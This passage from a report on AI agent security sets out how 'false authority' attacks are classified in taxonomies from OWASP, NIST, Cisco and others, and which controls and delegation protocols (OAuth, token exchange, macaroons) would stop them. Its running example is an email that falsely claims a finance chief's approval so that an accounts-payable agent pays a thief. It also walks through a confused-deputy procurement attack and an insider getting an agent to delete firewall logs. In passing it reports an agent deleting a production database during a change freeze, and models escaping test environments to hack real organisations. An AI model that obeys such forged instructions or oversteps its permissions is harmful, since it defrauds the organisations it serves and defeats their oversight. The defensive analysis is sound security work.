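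Sotiropoulos's description of ASI06 assumes an adversary. The false approvals that Cerruti and colleagues measured arose without one, when a model kept a poor summary of genuine records. They might count as cascading failures, which can start from a single fault, but that entry covers how an error spreads, not whether an approval is real.

ASI07 concerns messages that an attacker can spoof, alter or replay. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker registers a fake agent with a copied description, and the other agents accept it as a peer. Message signing and sender authentication address this, but they would not help when an honest agent relays "looks fine, but check the amount" as an approval, because the message does come from that agent. The release-candidate wording of ASI07 also mentions a lack of "semantic validation", which could extend the entry to messages whose meaning has changed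 on the way. *OWASP ASI03*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, uses ASI03 for the closely related problem of a low-privilege agent that "relays valid-looking instructions" to a more privileged one.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a separate academic taxonomy, comes closer to naming the problem. It describes attackers who impersonate trusted agents to inject instructions or tasks "with forged authority". But it lists this under communication between agents, whereas the thief in case B impersonates a person.

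#### Human-agent trust exploitation

ASI09 covers agents that mislead people, although its title could also cover people who mislead agents. In Sotiropoulos's example, a Copilot reports that a supplier payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified", although a poisoned memory entry had influenced the verification. A finance operator believes the report and approves the fraudulent payment. The registry's rule also requires that a human over-rely on the agent's output and take the consequential action. Case B falls outside ASI09 because the agent is deceived and takes the action itself.

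One incident can still involve deception in both directions. Suppose the company required a clerk to approve every change of bank details, and the agent told the clerk that the finance chief had already agreed. The thief would have deceived the agent with a false claim of authority, and the agent would then have deceived the clerk. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* puts both under one heading, "trust manipulation". This is convenient for describing the incident, but a tester would need to measure the two steps separately, because training clerks to question the agent would not make it more likely to doubt the thief's email.

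OWASP's announcement names real incidents for six of the ten entries. The four without one are identity and privilege abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures and human-agent trust. These examples are weak evidence of how often each problem happens, but the gaps may mean that well-known incidents in those four categories were harder to find in late 2025.

### NIST's taxonomy and its new index

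NIST's taxonomy is meant as a common vocabulary for attacks on machine-learning systems, while OWASP's list identifies the most critical risks. The taxonomy's 2025 edition, AI 100-2, classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage in the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge (NIST, 2025). It also introduced an index of attacks and mitigations so that other documents can refer to specific entries. Vassilev's presentation on that edition lists prompt injection and indirect prompt injection among the main classes of attack on generative AI, and agents among the updated subjects.

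Under those classes, cases A and B both look like indirect prompt injection, because the thief reaches the agent through an email. Typing the same lie into the agent's chat window would be direct injection. The attacker's goal is the same in A and B, though their knowledge may differ, since the thief in case B might know the payment ceiling and the supplier's name. But whether the payment goes through depends on the agent's permissions, which are a property of the victim's system.

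*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026) is a draft successor, SP 2400-102. NIST released it on 9 November 2026 and will take comments until 18 December. The abstract closely follows the 2025 one, with "SI" in place of "AI", and the keywords include "chatbot" but not "agent". But the focus has changed. NIST (2026) describes the draft as "focused on attacks on Agentic SI Systems" and says it has a new index of attacks on agents alongside the general index.

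NIST's announcement does not name the entries in the new index. Neither the announcement nor the abstract mentions impersonation, delegation or false approvals, so it is unclear whether false authority has an entry. If the entries depend only on the source of the text and the action requested, and not on whether the sender had the right to give the order, cases A and B will again be classified together.

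NIST intends the taxonomy to inform other standards and future practice guides, so an entry missing from the index could also be missing from those documents. Adding the entry during the comment period would be easier than correcting them later.

The lists also share some experts. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name Vassilev and Cisco's Hyrum Anderson among OWASP's expert reviewers, and Cisco describes Anderson as a co-author of NIST's taxonomy. This overlap helps keep the terminology consistent. It also means that if OWASP, NIST and Cisco all treat false authority as a kind of prompt injection, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups.

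### MITRE ATLAS, MAESTRO and Cisco's framework

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticised the limited coverage of agents in ATLAS and in OWASP's older list for language models, though Cisco was introducing its own framework at the time. A catalogue of techniques would probably group cases A and B together, because the thief uses the same technique in both, sending a message that falsely claims the finance chief's approval.

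MAESTRO, a threat-modelling method from the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the wider ecosystem of agents. A team then works out what could go wrong within and between the layers, so MAESTRO has no fixed place for either case. A team that used it well could find case B by asking who may change a supplier's bank details and how the agent would know, but one that looked only for ways around the payment software would find case A and might miss case B.

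Cisco revised its framework nine months after the first version. According to Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, the new version combines prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) under the heading Goal Hijacking. A new heading, Agentic Autonomy Failures, covers agents that go wrong without an identifiable outside instruction. One of its techniques is "excessive agency", where the agent "acts beyond the authority it was given".

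Cisco classifies a failure as Goal Hijacking when a user, attacker, tool response or poisoned document introduces the new direction, so cases A and B both belong there, although the wording above might seem to fit case A. The entry that mentions authority covers agents that exceed it on their own, while a false claim of authority comes under the entry for outside influence.

Comparing results across these lists requires care because similar events can be listed under different names. Cisco's example of excessive agency is a coding agent that deleted a production database in July 2025, during a ban on changes. Sotiropoulos uses what appears to be the same incident, at the software company Replit, to illustrate rogue agents.

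### Whether false authority needs its own category

Cisco merged prompt injection and jailbreaking into one category because researchers disagree about how to classify the hardest attacks, and because detectors become less reliable when they have to separate overlapping categories. It kept goal hijacking separate from an agent's own drift because the two need different controls.

Consistent labelling is a reason to treat false authority as one form of prompt injection. Many planted instructions are attributed to an administrator or quote a company policy, so if false authority were a separate category, people labelling attacks would often have to choose between two categories that both fit. Both also exploit the model's inability to establish from text alone who is entitled to instruct it. A category based on the persuasive use of authority would also have little experimental support, since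 appeals to authority did no better than average in the tests by Korgul and colleagues.

An argument based on controls supports the opposite conclusion. A filter for prompt injection looks for instructions in material that should contain only data. The accounts-payable agent's inbox is full of legitimate requests, and a filter strict enough to stop case B would also block real requests from suppliers who have changed banks. The company needs a way to check whether the finance chief approved the change, which better detection of suspicious text does not provide.

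In the display-name case, the researcher wrote to the agent directly rather than planting a document. Shapira and colleagues traced the failure to the agent's reliance on "presented identity" where it needed cryptographic or multi-factor authentication. The researcher's messages could count as direct prompt injection, but a developer could not tell from that label what to fix.

Filing false authority under prompt injection would also change the tests. In a typical prompt injection test, the agent fails if it obeys the planted text at all, so testers would have no reason to include the genuine version of case B, which the agent should obey.

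The case for a separate category is therefore stronger if the category is defined by the missing approval rather than by how the message sounds. It could cover any incident in which an agent acted on an approval that no entitled person had given, whether or not the action was within the agent's permissions. This would include case B and the false approvals that arise without an attacker. People labelling incidents could settle most cases by checking the organisation's records, without judging whether an email sounded authoritative.

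OWASP could add the definition to ASI03 as a named pattern, or NIST could give it a line in the new index, so OWASP's list would not need an eleventh entry. The registry already allows several OWASP codes per incident, so case B could have one code for how the message arrived and another for the missing approval. Either addition would be easy to write but would take more work to use than the present categories, because whoever classified an incident would need a reliable record of who had approved what, kept where the agent could not change it.

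## Security controls and government guidance for agents

A reliable record of who approved what would help investigators classify an incident like case B. It could also prevent one if the payment software checked the record for an approval before releasing the money. That check would be a security control, and many organisations choose their controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI agents but had not finished by December 2026. Security agencies and AI companies have published their own guidance, some of which deals with false approvals more directly than the catalogue does.

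### How the catalogue and its overlays work

SP 800-53 sorts its controls into families with two-letter codes, such as AC for access control and AT for awareness and training. Each control has a requirement and a discussion of how to meet it. Many controls also have optional "enhancements" that add to the basic requirement, and some have blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to repeat a test. NIST wrote the catalogue for threats as different as hostile attacks, human errors and natural disasters, so no organisation needs all of it. NIST also publishes baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact.

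An overlay adapts the catalogue further for one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* says an overlay can select controls, change their wording, add guidance and fill in the blanks. An annotated outline from NIST (2026) illustrates this for predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes from past data, such as when a machine will need repair. For vulnerability scanning, the outline fills in the blank for frequency, so organisations should scan when they deploy the system, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals based on risk. For least privilege, the outline does not change the requirement, but adds to the discussion that the control applies to "non-human identities", including AI agents.

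To write an overlay, NIST first matches the attacks in its taxonomy to controls, then identifies the controls that an organisation should already have from the moderate baseline, and finally tailors controls to the use case. Each entry in the outline ends with the codes of the attacks it addresses. If false approvals have no code, nothing in the first step would lead NIST to tailor a control to them. The outline uses the 2025 taxonomy, but the overlay for agents could use the November 2026 draft instead.

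Guidance written for predictive AI will not always suit agents. The outline's entry on detecting unauthorized commands recommends checking incoming data for system-level commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This makes sense for a model that receives sensor readings, which should not contain commands. For language models, David C warned against this comparison with SQL injection. The check also would not help in case B, because the thief's email contains an ordinary business request and no system command.

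### The unfinished overlays for agents

NIST released a concept paper for the project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), on 14 August 2025. The announcement, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, listed use cases for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and AI developers. Slides from that September, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), explain that NIST chose SP 800-53 as a starting point because the controls for AI would "largely be similar to those required for any type of software" and many organisations already knew its controls.

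According to MeriTalk, the concept paper also assumed that organisations had basic safeguards such as access control and incident response. Those safeguards cover case A, because a payment ceiling is ordinary access control. Case B is harder to cover with safeguards borrowed from ordinary software, because such software seldom has to assess whether an email is credible.

The January 2026 outline set out five volumes. The last to be released, IR 8605D, would combine the single-agent and multi-agent overlays. NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes, an overview and the predictive AI overlay, by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, a quarter that ended on 30 June. It expected to complete the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

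On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, or COSIS, to comply with the executive order on terminology. The five use cases stayed the same, and NIST did not alter documents it had already issued, so both names are still in use. On 2 December, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, had no draft of either agent overlay. Its only overlay text was the January outline for predictive AI, so the project appears to be behind schedule. Until NIST publishes IR 8605D, an organisation that wants to apply SP 800-53 to an agent has to tailor the controls itself.

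### Controls that bear on false authority

The accounts-payable company could start with five controls already in the catalogue.

| Control | What it requires | Effect in case A | Effect in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access enforcement (AC-3) | The system enforces the permissions that the organisation has approved | Blocks the payment | Allows the payment |
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Users and the software acting for them get only the access their tasks need | Justifies the $5,000 ceiling and the list of payees | None, unless the company decides that the agent does not need to edit bank details |
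| Service identification and authentication (IA-9) | Chosen services and applications prove their identity before communicating | None, because the claim arrives in an ordinary email | None, for the same reason |
| Penetration testing (CA-8) | Testers attack chosen systems as often as the organisation specifies | Confirms that the payment software refuses | Reveals the weakness only if testers send a believable false approval |
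| Literacy training (AT-2) | System users learn to recognise threats, including social engineering | Prepares staff but not the agent | Prepares staff but not the agent |

Access enforcement has an optional enhancement, "dual authorization", which requires two authorized people to approve an action before the system carries it out. If the company applied this to changes of bank details, the thief's email would fail, as long as both people recorded their approval in the payment software themselves. If the agent could record an approval on their behalf after reading an email, the enhancement would add no protection.

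Service authentication is more useful between agents. It would stop an impostor from posing as the agent that handles the finance chief's mail, but it would not stop the real agent from misreporting an approval.

Penetration testing could include case B without any change to the catalogue. An enhancement for red-team exercises, which simulate a determined adversary, already allows social engineering by email and telephone. The testers would only have to aim some of those emails at the agent. But the organisation chooses which systems to test and under what rules, so it could also satisfy the control by testing only versions of case A.

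NIST's overlays assume the moderate baseline, which includes access enforcement, least privilege and training on social engineering. Only the high baseline includes penetration testing, and none of the baselines includes service authentication. An organisation that follows the moderate baseline must therefore train its staff about impostors, but it need not commission a penetration test to find out whether an impostor could fool its agent.

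The January outline would add penetration testing for predictive AI. It lists nearly 60 controls and enhancements for possible inclusion, but none from the authentication or training families. NIST called the list incomplete, and an overlay for agents may well differ.

#### Whether the training control covers agents

As written, the training control covers only people. It requires training for system users, such as managers, senior executives and contractors, and its enhancement on social engineering concerns attempts to trick an individual. The least-privilege control, however, expressly covers software processes that act on behalf of users. The accounts-payable agent is such a process, so SP 800-53 restricts what it can access but does not require anyone to prepare it for a message from someone impersonating the finance chief.

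NIST could close this gap in IR 8605D by adding guidance to the training control, though a course for employees is hard to adapt for a model. The enhancement covers training staff to recognise and report social engineering. An agent cannot recognise a well-written false approval from its text alone, but its developers can make it report every request of a certain type. The accounts-payable agent, for example, would pass each change of bank details to a person, however convincing the email was. The organisation could then test whether the agent did this, which is easier than measuring whether it had become suitably suspicious.

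### What the guidance asks for on approvals

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published joint guidance on agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would probably exclude an agent that pays suppliers. In August, after an incident involving an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this advice for individuals and recommended that a person review and approve what agents do.

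The agencies evidently expect some organisations to go further, because several of their examples involve money. In one, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then exploits the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The agencies call this a confused deputy.

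Another example is closer to a false claim of authority. An agent that installs software updates can write to any file on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow this. It doesn't check whether the insider is in the privileged IT group, which he or she is not, and the insider never claims to be an administrator.

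To prevent this, the agencies recommend checking each requester's identity against a list of users or agents, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Either measure would work against the insider, who has a company account. The identity check would do little in case B, because the thief has no account and makes the request through an email that the agent is supposed to read.

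#### Signed instructions and human approval

The agencies also recommend cryptographic signatures for "authorised commands and instructions". A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and software can check it without judging how the message reads. This would stop case B if the company required the finance chief's signature on each change of bank details. But the guidance does not specify which messages count as instructions. The company might sign only the agent's general task, such as "process today's invoices", and treat supplier emails as information for that task. The agent could then still pay the thief while acting on a validly signed task.

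The agencies say that agents should not take high-impact actions without prior human approval, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need it. The second condition is important for false authority because, if the agent decided when to ask, a message stating that the finance chief had already approved a payment would give it a reason not to ask.

They also suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person approve as well when the stakes are high. Approval by several agents would add little in case B if they all relied on the same email. The agencies also advise checking critical parts of an agent's output against multiple sources. Calling the supplier on a number already on file would provide a source independent of the email.

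#### What untrusted content may authorize

OpenAI, which sells agents, gives the clearest statement of the requirement in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs. The guide lists attacks to test and what each test should confirm. For prompt injection, the test should confirm that "untrusted content cannot authorize sensitive actions." Under this rule, the agent in case B could learn from an email that a supplier has changed banks, but it could not treat the email as the finance chief's approval. The rule applies whether or not the agent finds the email suspicious, and the agent can still act once a real approval arrives by another route.

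OpenAI's guide also describes an invoice agent, which notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and amount may be permitted, but renewal commits the company to a contract, which is outside the agent's task. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for new commitments.

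Both the renewal and case B would pass every check in the payment software. The limit on the task would catch the renewal but not case B, because updating bank details and paying known suppliers are what the accounts-payable agent is for. Catching case B therefore depends on the independent approval, and on the company requiring it at the right point.

OpenAI's advice on when an agent's action needs an independent check is not entirely consistent. Its checklist calls for one before actions "such as sending funds, changing records or contacting customers", which, taken literally, includes paying any invoice. Elsewhere, the guide allows the agent to pay routine invoices without a check. The company could reconcile the two by requiring approval for each change of bank details and letting the agent pay accounts whose details have not changed.

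The approver also needs the right information. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. In case B, a clerk who saw only the supplier's name and $4,800 would have little reason to object, but would have a reason to telephone if the request also showed that the money was going to an account added that morning.

The guide also offers a way to estimate the damage if the approval is missing. It defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else makes an independent decision. For the company, this is the total the agent could pay out before anyone reviews the account. That total can exceed the $5,000 payment ceiling, because the ceiling applies to each payment and the thief can send more than one email.

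OpenAI holds the organisation that deploys an agent responsible for the outcome, so building these checks is largely left to OpenAI's customers. Neither OpenAI's guide nor the Five Eyes guidance requires anyone to build them.

#### Broader guidance from NIST and OWASP

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025; NIST IR 8596) is more general. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes that organisations should achieve, and a profile sets priorities among them for a particular setting. This profile appeared as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and was open for comment until 30 January 2026. According to NIST, it covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Case B falls under securing AI systems.

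The framework leaves the choice of safeguards to the organisation. One of its outcomes, PR.AA-05, concerns access permissions. The company could achieve it by setting a sensible ceiling and payee list, but the agent would still pay the thief. A company using the profile would therefore need a more detailed source for a rule on approvals.

OWASP moved from threats towards safeguards with *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a guide for builders and defenders published on 10 November 2026. Its subjects include identity and access controls, protection of running agents, and assurance testing, for both single agents and groups. A rule that agents must verify approvals would fit under access controls, and a test of that rule under assurance testing. OWASP's short description of the guide does not mention approvals or impersonation.

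### Control incidents and what their definition leaves out

If these safeguards fail, the company has to classify the incident. In ten practices published in October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. According to a footnote, actions resulting from an adversarial prompt injection or a backdoor deliberately built into the model count as instructed.

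Under this definition, case B is not a control incident because the thief directed the payment. Another footnote lists unauthorized financial transactions as a possible control incident, but this applies only when the agent acts without such direction. If the agent had invented the finance chief's approval itself and sent the same $4,800 to the same account, the payment could qualify.

The exclusion makes sense given the events that led to the guidance. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said over the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies note that the practices may also apply to organisations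 that deploy such agents.

Case B would still count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, because NIST's existing definition includes events that jeopardise the integrity of information "without lawful authority", and the thief has had a supplier's bank record falsified. The agencies classify an incident as a control incident if the system is its source and as a cybersecurity incident if the system is its target. A confused deputy fits neither role neatly, since the accounts-payable agent is the source of the payment but someone else is using it.

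The practices recommend drills, severity scores and reporting channels, all for control incidents, so a company could follow them and never rehearse a false approval. It might also fail to record close calls. A "near-miss" is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, so a false approval that a clerk caught at the last moment would not count as one.

The definition also depends on the cause of the incident, which investigators may not know at first. The company initially sees only a payment that nobody approved. A thief might have sent a forged email, or the agent might have kept a poor summary of an earlier conversation, as in the experiments by Cerruti and colleagues. The definition excludes the first case but would probably include the second if the consequences were serious. To tell the two apart, the company needs to preserve the original email, the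 agent's memory and the log of its actions before it knows which procedure applies.

Cisco separates outside attacks from an agent's own failures on the grounds that they need different controls. This reasoning is sound for an agent that breaks out of a test environment, where filtering its incoming messages would not help. It is weaker for a missing approval, because the company can stop the payment by checking the original record, whether the false approval came from a thief or from the agent's own memory.

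Several of the ten practices would help against false authority, even though the definition excludes it. They include limiting agents to the access their tasks need, giving them instructions that state the scope of those tasks, and testing control measures with both people and AI systems before relying on them. The company could include forged approvals in those tests with little extra work. Johnson notes that the agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. This applies to case B because a monitoring model that read the thief's email would have no better way to verify it than the agent had.

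NIST may eventually bring the two kinds of incident together. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced IR 8621, a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Its list of future work includes an update to SP 800-61, NIST's general guidelines on incident response. That update could include a procedure for responding to actions taken on an approval that nobody gave. A company could start the procedure before it knew whether an attacker was involved.

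## Identity and delegation protocols, and what they can prove

Identity and delegation protocols put permissions in a form that software can verify. Payment software, for example, can check whether the finance chief approved a payment only if the approval is in such a form. The protocols let a service establish which agent is calling, whom the agent works for and what that person has allowed it to do, without relying on anything the agent has read or written. Most of them are older than AI agents, and several organisations are now adapting them for agents.

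### How an agent gets permission to act

OAuth is a widely used protocol for giving one program limited access to an account in another without sharing a password. Suppose the accounts-payable agent needs to use the company's payment service on the finance chief's behalf. Under OAuth, this takes four steps:

1. The agent sends the finance chief's browser to an authorization server, along with a list of the permissions it wants.
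2. The finance chief logs in there, reads the list on a consent screen and agrees to it. The agent never receives the password.
3. The server sends the agent a short-lived code, which the agent trades for an access token. A safeguard called PKCE stops anyone who intercepts the code from using it.
4. The agent attaches the token to each request it sends to the payment service, which checks that the token is valid and covers the request.

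The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the leading way to connect models to tools and data. Its original design had no authentication. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that developers working on MCP have settled on OAuth 2.1.

The token from step 3 may not show whether the finance chief or an agent is making a request. Token exchange, an extension of OAuth, can fix this. The agent presents the finance chief's token together with proof of its own identity, and the authorization server issues a new token that names both. For the accounts-payable agent, the new token might contain these fields:

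| Field | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The finance chief | Whose authority the agent is using |
| Actor | The accounts-payable agent | Which program is using it |
| Audience | The payment service | Where the token is valid |
| Expiry | 5 p.m. today | When the token stops working |
| Authorization details | Pay listed suppliers up to $5,000 at a time; update suppliers' bank details | What the agent may do |

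The authorization server signs the token, so the payment service can detect any alteration. Basic OAuth permissions, called scopes, are short labels such as "payments" and are poorly suited to expressing a $5,000 ceiling. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which can carry more specific terms like those in the last row.

The chain of delegation can break when another program sits between the agent and the service. According to South, MCP has not fully standardised how a tool server logs in to the service behind it, so developers often write their own solutions. If a tool server used one powerful account for all its users, the payment service could not tell on whose authority a request was made. The tool server would then be a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare.

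### When the agent logs in as the user

Many organisations use none of these protocols and let the agent log in as a person. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right. Another 45.6% give them shared API keys, which are fixed codes that work for anyone who has them, and the rest give them credentials made for people.

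An agent that logs in as the finance chief has all of the finance chief's authority. If the finance chief can pay $48,000 to a new account, the agent can too, and case A succeeds.

Impersonation also makes the records misleading. In case B, the payment service's log would show that the finance chief made the payment, which would seem to confirm the thief's story. NIST warns that sharing credentials undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they can't credibly deny it. With a token that names both parties, the log would show that the agent made the payment under the finance chief's authority. This wouldn't prevent the theft, but investigators would know to look at what the agent had read.

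Some agents operate websites through a browser, clicking and typing as a person would. South points out that these agents bypass the usual checks on programs. If the accounts-payable agent used the bank's website in a browser where the finance chief had already logged in, the bank would receive no token naming the agent and might not know an agent was involved. NIST sees a similar problem with consumers' agents. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

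### Workload identity, stolen tokens and revocation

The actor field is useful only if the authorization server can verify that the program requesting the token is the accounts-payable agent. Workload identity lets the server check this. A workload is one running copy of a program, and the same agent may run as thousands of copies at once. Under SPIFFE, a standard for workload identity, an identity service checks properties of the running process and issues it a short-lived certificate or token. The copy uses this credential to prove what it is, so it doesn't need a password stored in a file, where someone might find it.

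Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE as the most mature option for authenticating agents, but they note that it authenticates "the container and not the content". A SPIFFE certificate would prove that the accounts-payable agent sent a payment request, but not whether the thief's email had prompted the agent to send it.

Stolen tokens are a separate problem. An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties the token to the agent's secret key. The agent signs each request with the key, and the service refuses a token that arrives without a matching signature. Mutual TLS similarly ties the token to the agent's certificate. MCP also requires each token to specify the server it is for, so a token stolen from one server is useless at another. None of these protections applies in case B, because the attacker never has a token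 and gets the agent to use its own.

The company also needs a way to withdraw permission. If the finance chief leaves, the agent's authority should end, along with any authority it has passed on. Short expiry times limit the damage from a late withdrawal. But South notes that long tasks can run past the expiry of their first token, so the agent needs a way to renew it. Each renewal is a chance to check whether the permission still stands.

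Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, recommend checking authority when the agent acts. If the system cannot complete the check, for example because the network is down, it should refuse the action. They also point out an unavoidable race, in which someone withdraws a permission just as an agent uses it. An organisation has to decide in advance whether such an action may finish.

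Revocation is harder when agents share helpers. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes a system called VERA that treats delegations as links in a graph. If the accounts-payable agent and a purchasing agent both delegate to the same document reader, the reader keeps working after one link is cancelled, as long as the other is still valid.

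### Why authority should only get narrower

An agent may pass part of its work to another agent, which may pass part of that to a third. Let A(0) be the set of actions that the finance chief may take, A(1) the set that the accounts-payable agent may take, and so on down the chain. The rule of attenuation is:

A(n+1) ⊆ A(n)

Each delegate may do only what the previous one could. It follows that A(n) ⊆ A(0) for every n, so no agent in the chain may do anything the finance chief could not.

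Macaroons, a type of token, enforce the rule with arithmetic. The issuer computes a first signature from a secret key k and the token's identifier. Each restriction, called a caveat, produces a new signature from the previous one:

s(0) = HMAC(k, identifier)

s(i+1) = HMAC(s(i), caveat(i+1))

HMAC is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone who has the token can add a caveat such as "read only", compute the next signature, and pass the token on with only the new signature. The recipient can add more caveats but cannot remove "read only", because that would require recovering the earlier signature. The issuer can check the final signature by recomputing the whole chain from the secret key k.

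Attenuation limits each delegate's authority separately but does not limit their total. Suppose the company lets the accounts-payable agent spend $20,000 a day, and the agent gives each of three sub-agents the same allowance. Even if each sub-agent stays within its allowance, together they could spend $60,000 a day unless the payment service keeps one running total for all of them. For this reason, Zhou and Zhang's Bounded Agents system tracks budgets and past actions.

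The rule also depends on how well someone chose the first set. The company put changes of bank details in A(1) because the accounts-payable agent needs that permission, and narrower sets further down the chain don't limit what that agent can do with it. South calls this a conflict between flexible agents and least privilege, because the less predictable a task is, the more permission the agent needs in advance.

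### Proposals for adapting the protocols

The basic proposal is authenticated delegation, which would let a bank or shop verify whom an agent acts for. South worked on it before the OpenID paper. According to Zhou and Zhang, such a scheme uses existing identity protocols to link the user, the agent and the permitted scope.

The OpenID Foundation paper of October 2025 is mainly about the limits of this approach. OAuth 2.1 works well when one organisation controls everything and the user is present while the agent works. South finds it weaker when agents cross between organisations, continue after the user has gone, delegate to further agents, or serve several people at once. For example, a clerk and the finance chief might both give the accounts-payable agent orders in a shared chat channel, although only the finance chief may approve a large payment. According to South, no popular protocol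 supports such shared agents.

That paper also identifies a difficulty with the instructions themselves. When a person clicks a button or fills in a form, the software gets a clear record of what they want. An agent may instead receive a scanned invoice with a voice message, or a long email thread containing a request, and must infer from this how much authority the person meant to delegate. OAuth records what the finance chief agreed to on the consent screen but does not interpret the emails that arrive afterwards.

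AIMS is a draft architecture for identifying and authorizing agents. It is an individual submission to an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group on workload identity, so it has no standing as a standard. Otsuka and colleagues report that it combines existing standards, adds "dual-identity" credentials, and covers an agent's life from creation to retirement. As of their April 2026 review, the draft's security sections, which would be expected to address manipulated agents, had not been written.

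The Decentralized Identity Foundation's document, by Bucci and Lu, is less advanced as a specification: it is marked as a pre-draft, and its abstract still reads "add text here". But it usefully points out that a credential may show that an agent can perform a class of actions without recording the purposes and conditions that the person had in mind. Unlike a human delegate, who might ask when unsure about those conditions, an automated one acts as far as its rules allow. Bucci and Lu therefore want the terms of a delegation to travel with it from one system to the next.

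#### NIST's project

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of NIST, is planning a practical demonstration. NIST published the center's concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026), on 5 February, with comments due by 2 April. The paper consists largely of questions for industry on topics such as how agents differ from other software, which metadata should identify them, and controls against prompt injection. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

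Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the project would examine ways to trace each action to the agent that took it, and then to the person who delegated the permission. In case B, the trace would correctly lead to the finance chief, who gave the agent general permission to pay suppliers. It would not show that the finance chief never approved this payment, unless the system also recorded individual approvals.

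Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the project does not aim to manage access for external agents from untrusted sources, though later work may. If a supplier, or someone posing as one, used an agent to send the company invoices, that agent could fall outside the project's scope.

NIST has since published two blog posts on the subject. The first, in August, explains why agents should not share people's passwords, hold permanent keys or have broad access. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October. NIST had announced it as covering the principles that durable agent systems need. The posts indicate what the project's later guidance may contain, but they are not binding.

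### How much the existing standards cover

Two reviews in 2026 compared existing standards with what agents need. Otsuka and colleagues drew on about 80 sources, including standards, regulations, research papers and vendors' reports. They examined what each document did for authentication, authorization and delegation, credentials, and governance, then gave it a verdict.

Only workload identity, meaning SPIFFE and related IETF work, was rated ready for production. OAuth 2.0, MCP, the OpenID Foundation's proposals and AIMS were each rated "partial". SAML, an older protocol for logging in to many services with one account, failed because it assumes a person at a browser. NIST's concept paper was rated "directional", meaning it was sound in outline but didn't explain how to build anything. The standards were generally strongest at proving what an agent is and weakest at tracing authority through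 several delegations.

The review identifies five gaps: verifying intent, accounting for repeated delegation, protecting the integrity of an agent's identity, enforcing governance, and keeping the system workable. It concludes that the gaps are structural and that more engineering alone will not close them. These are the reviewers' judgments, and some may already be out of date because MCP revised its authorization rules in July.

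*Delegation Without Trust*, dated 31 August 2026, is more optimistic about engineering. It assumes that an attacker fully controls what the model writes. A system passes if the agent still cannot exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it, cannot use a stolen credential from another workload, and leaves a record that traces its actions. The two researchers derived eight requirements from this test and rated nine existing standards against them.

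| Requirement | Standards rated as meeting it directly |
|---|---|
| Authority traces back to a person's grant | Token exchange, Macaroons, Biscuit (a similar token) |
| Each delegation can only narrow authority | Macaroons, Biscuit |
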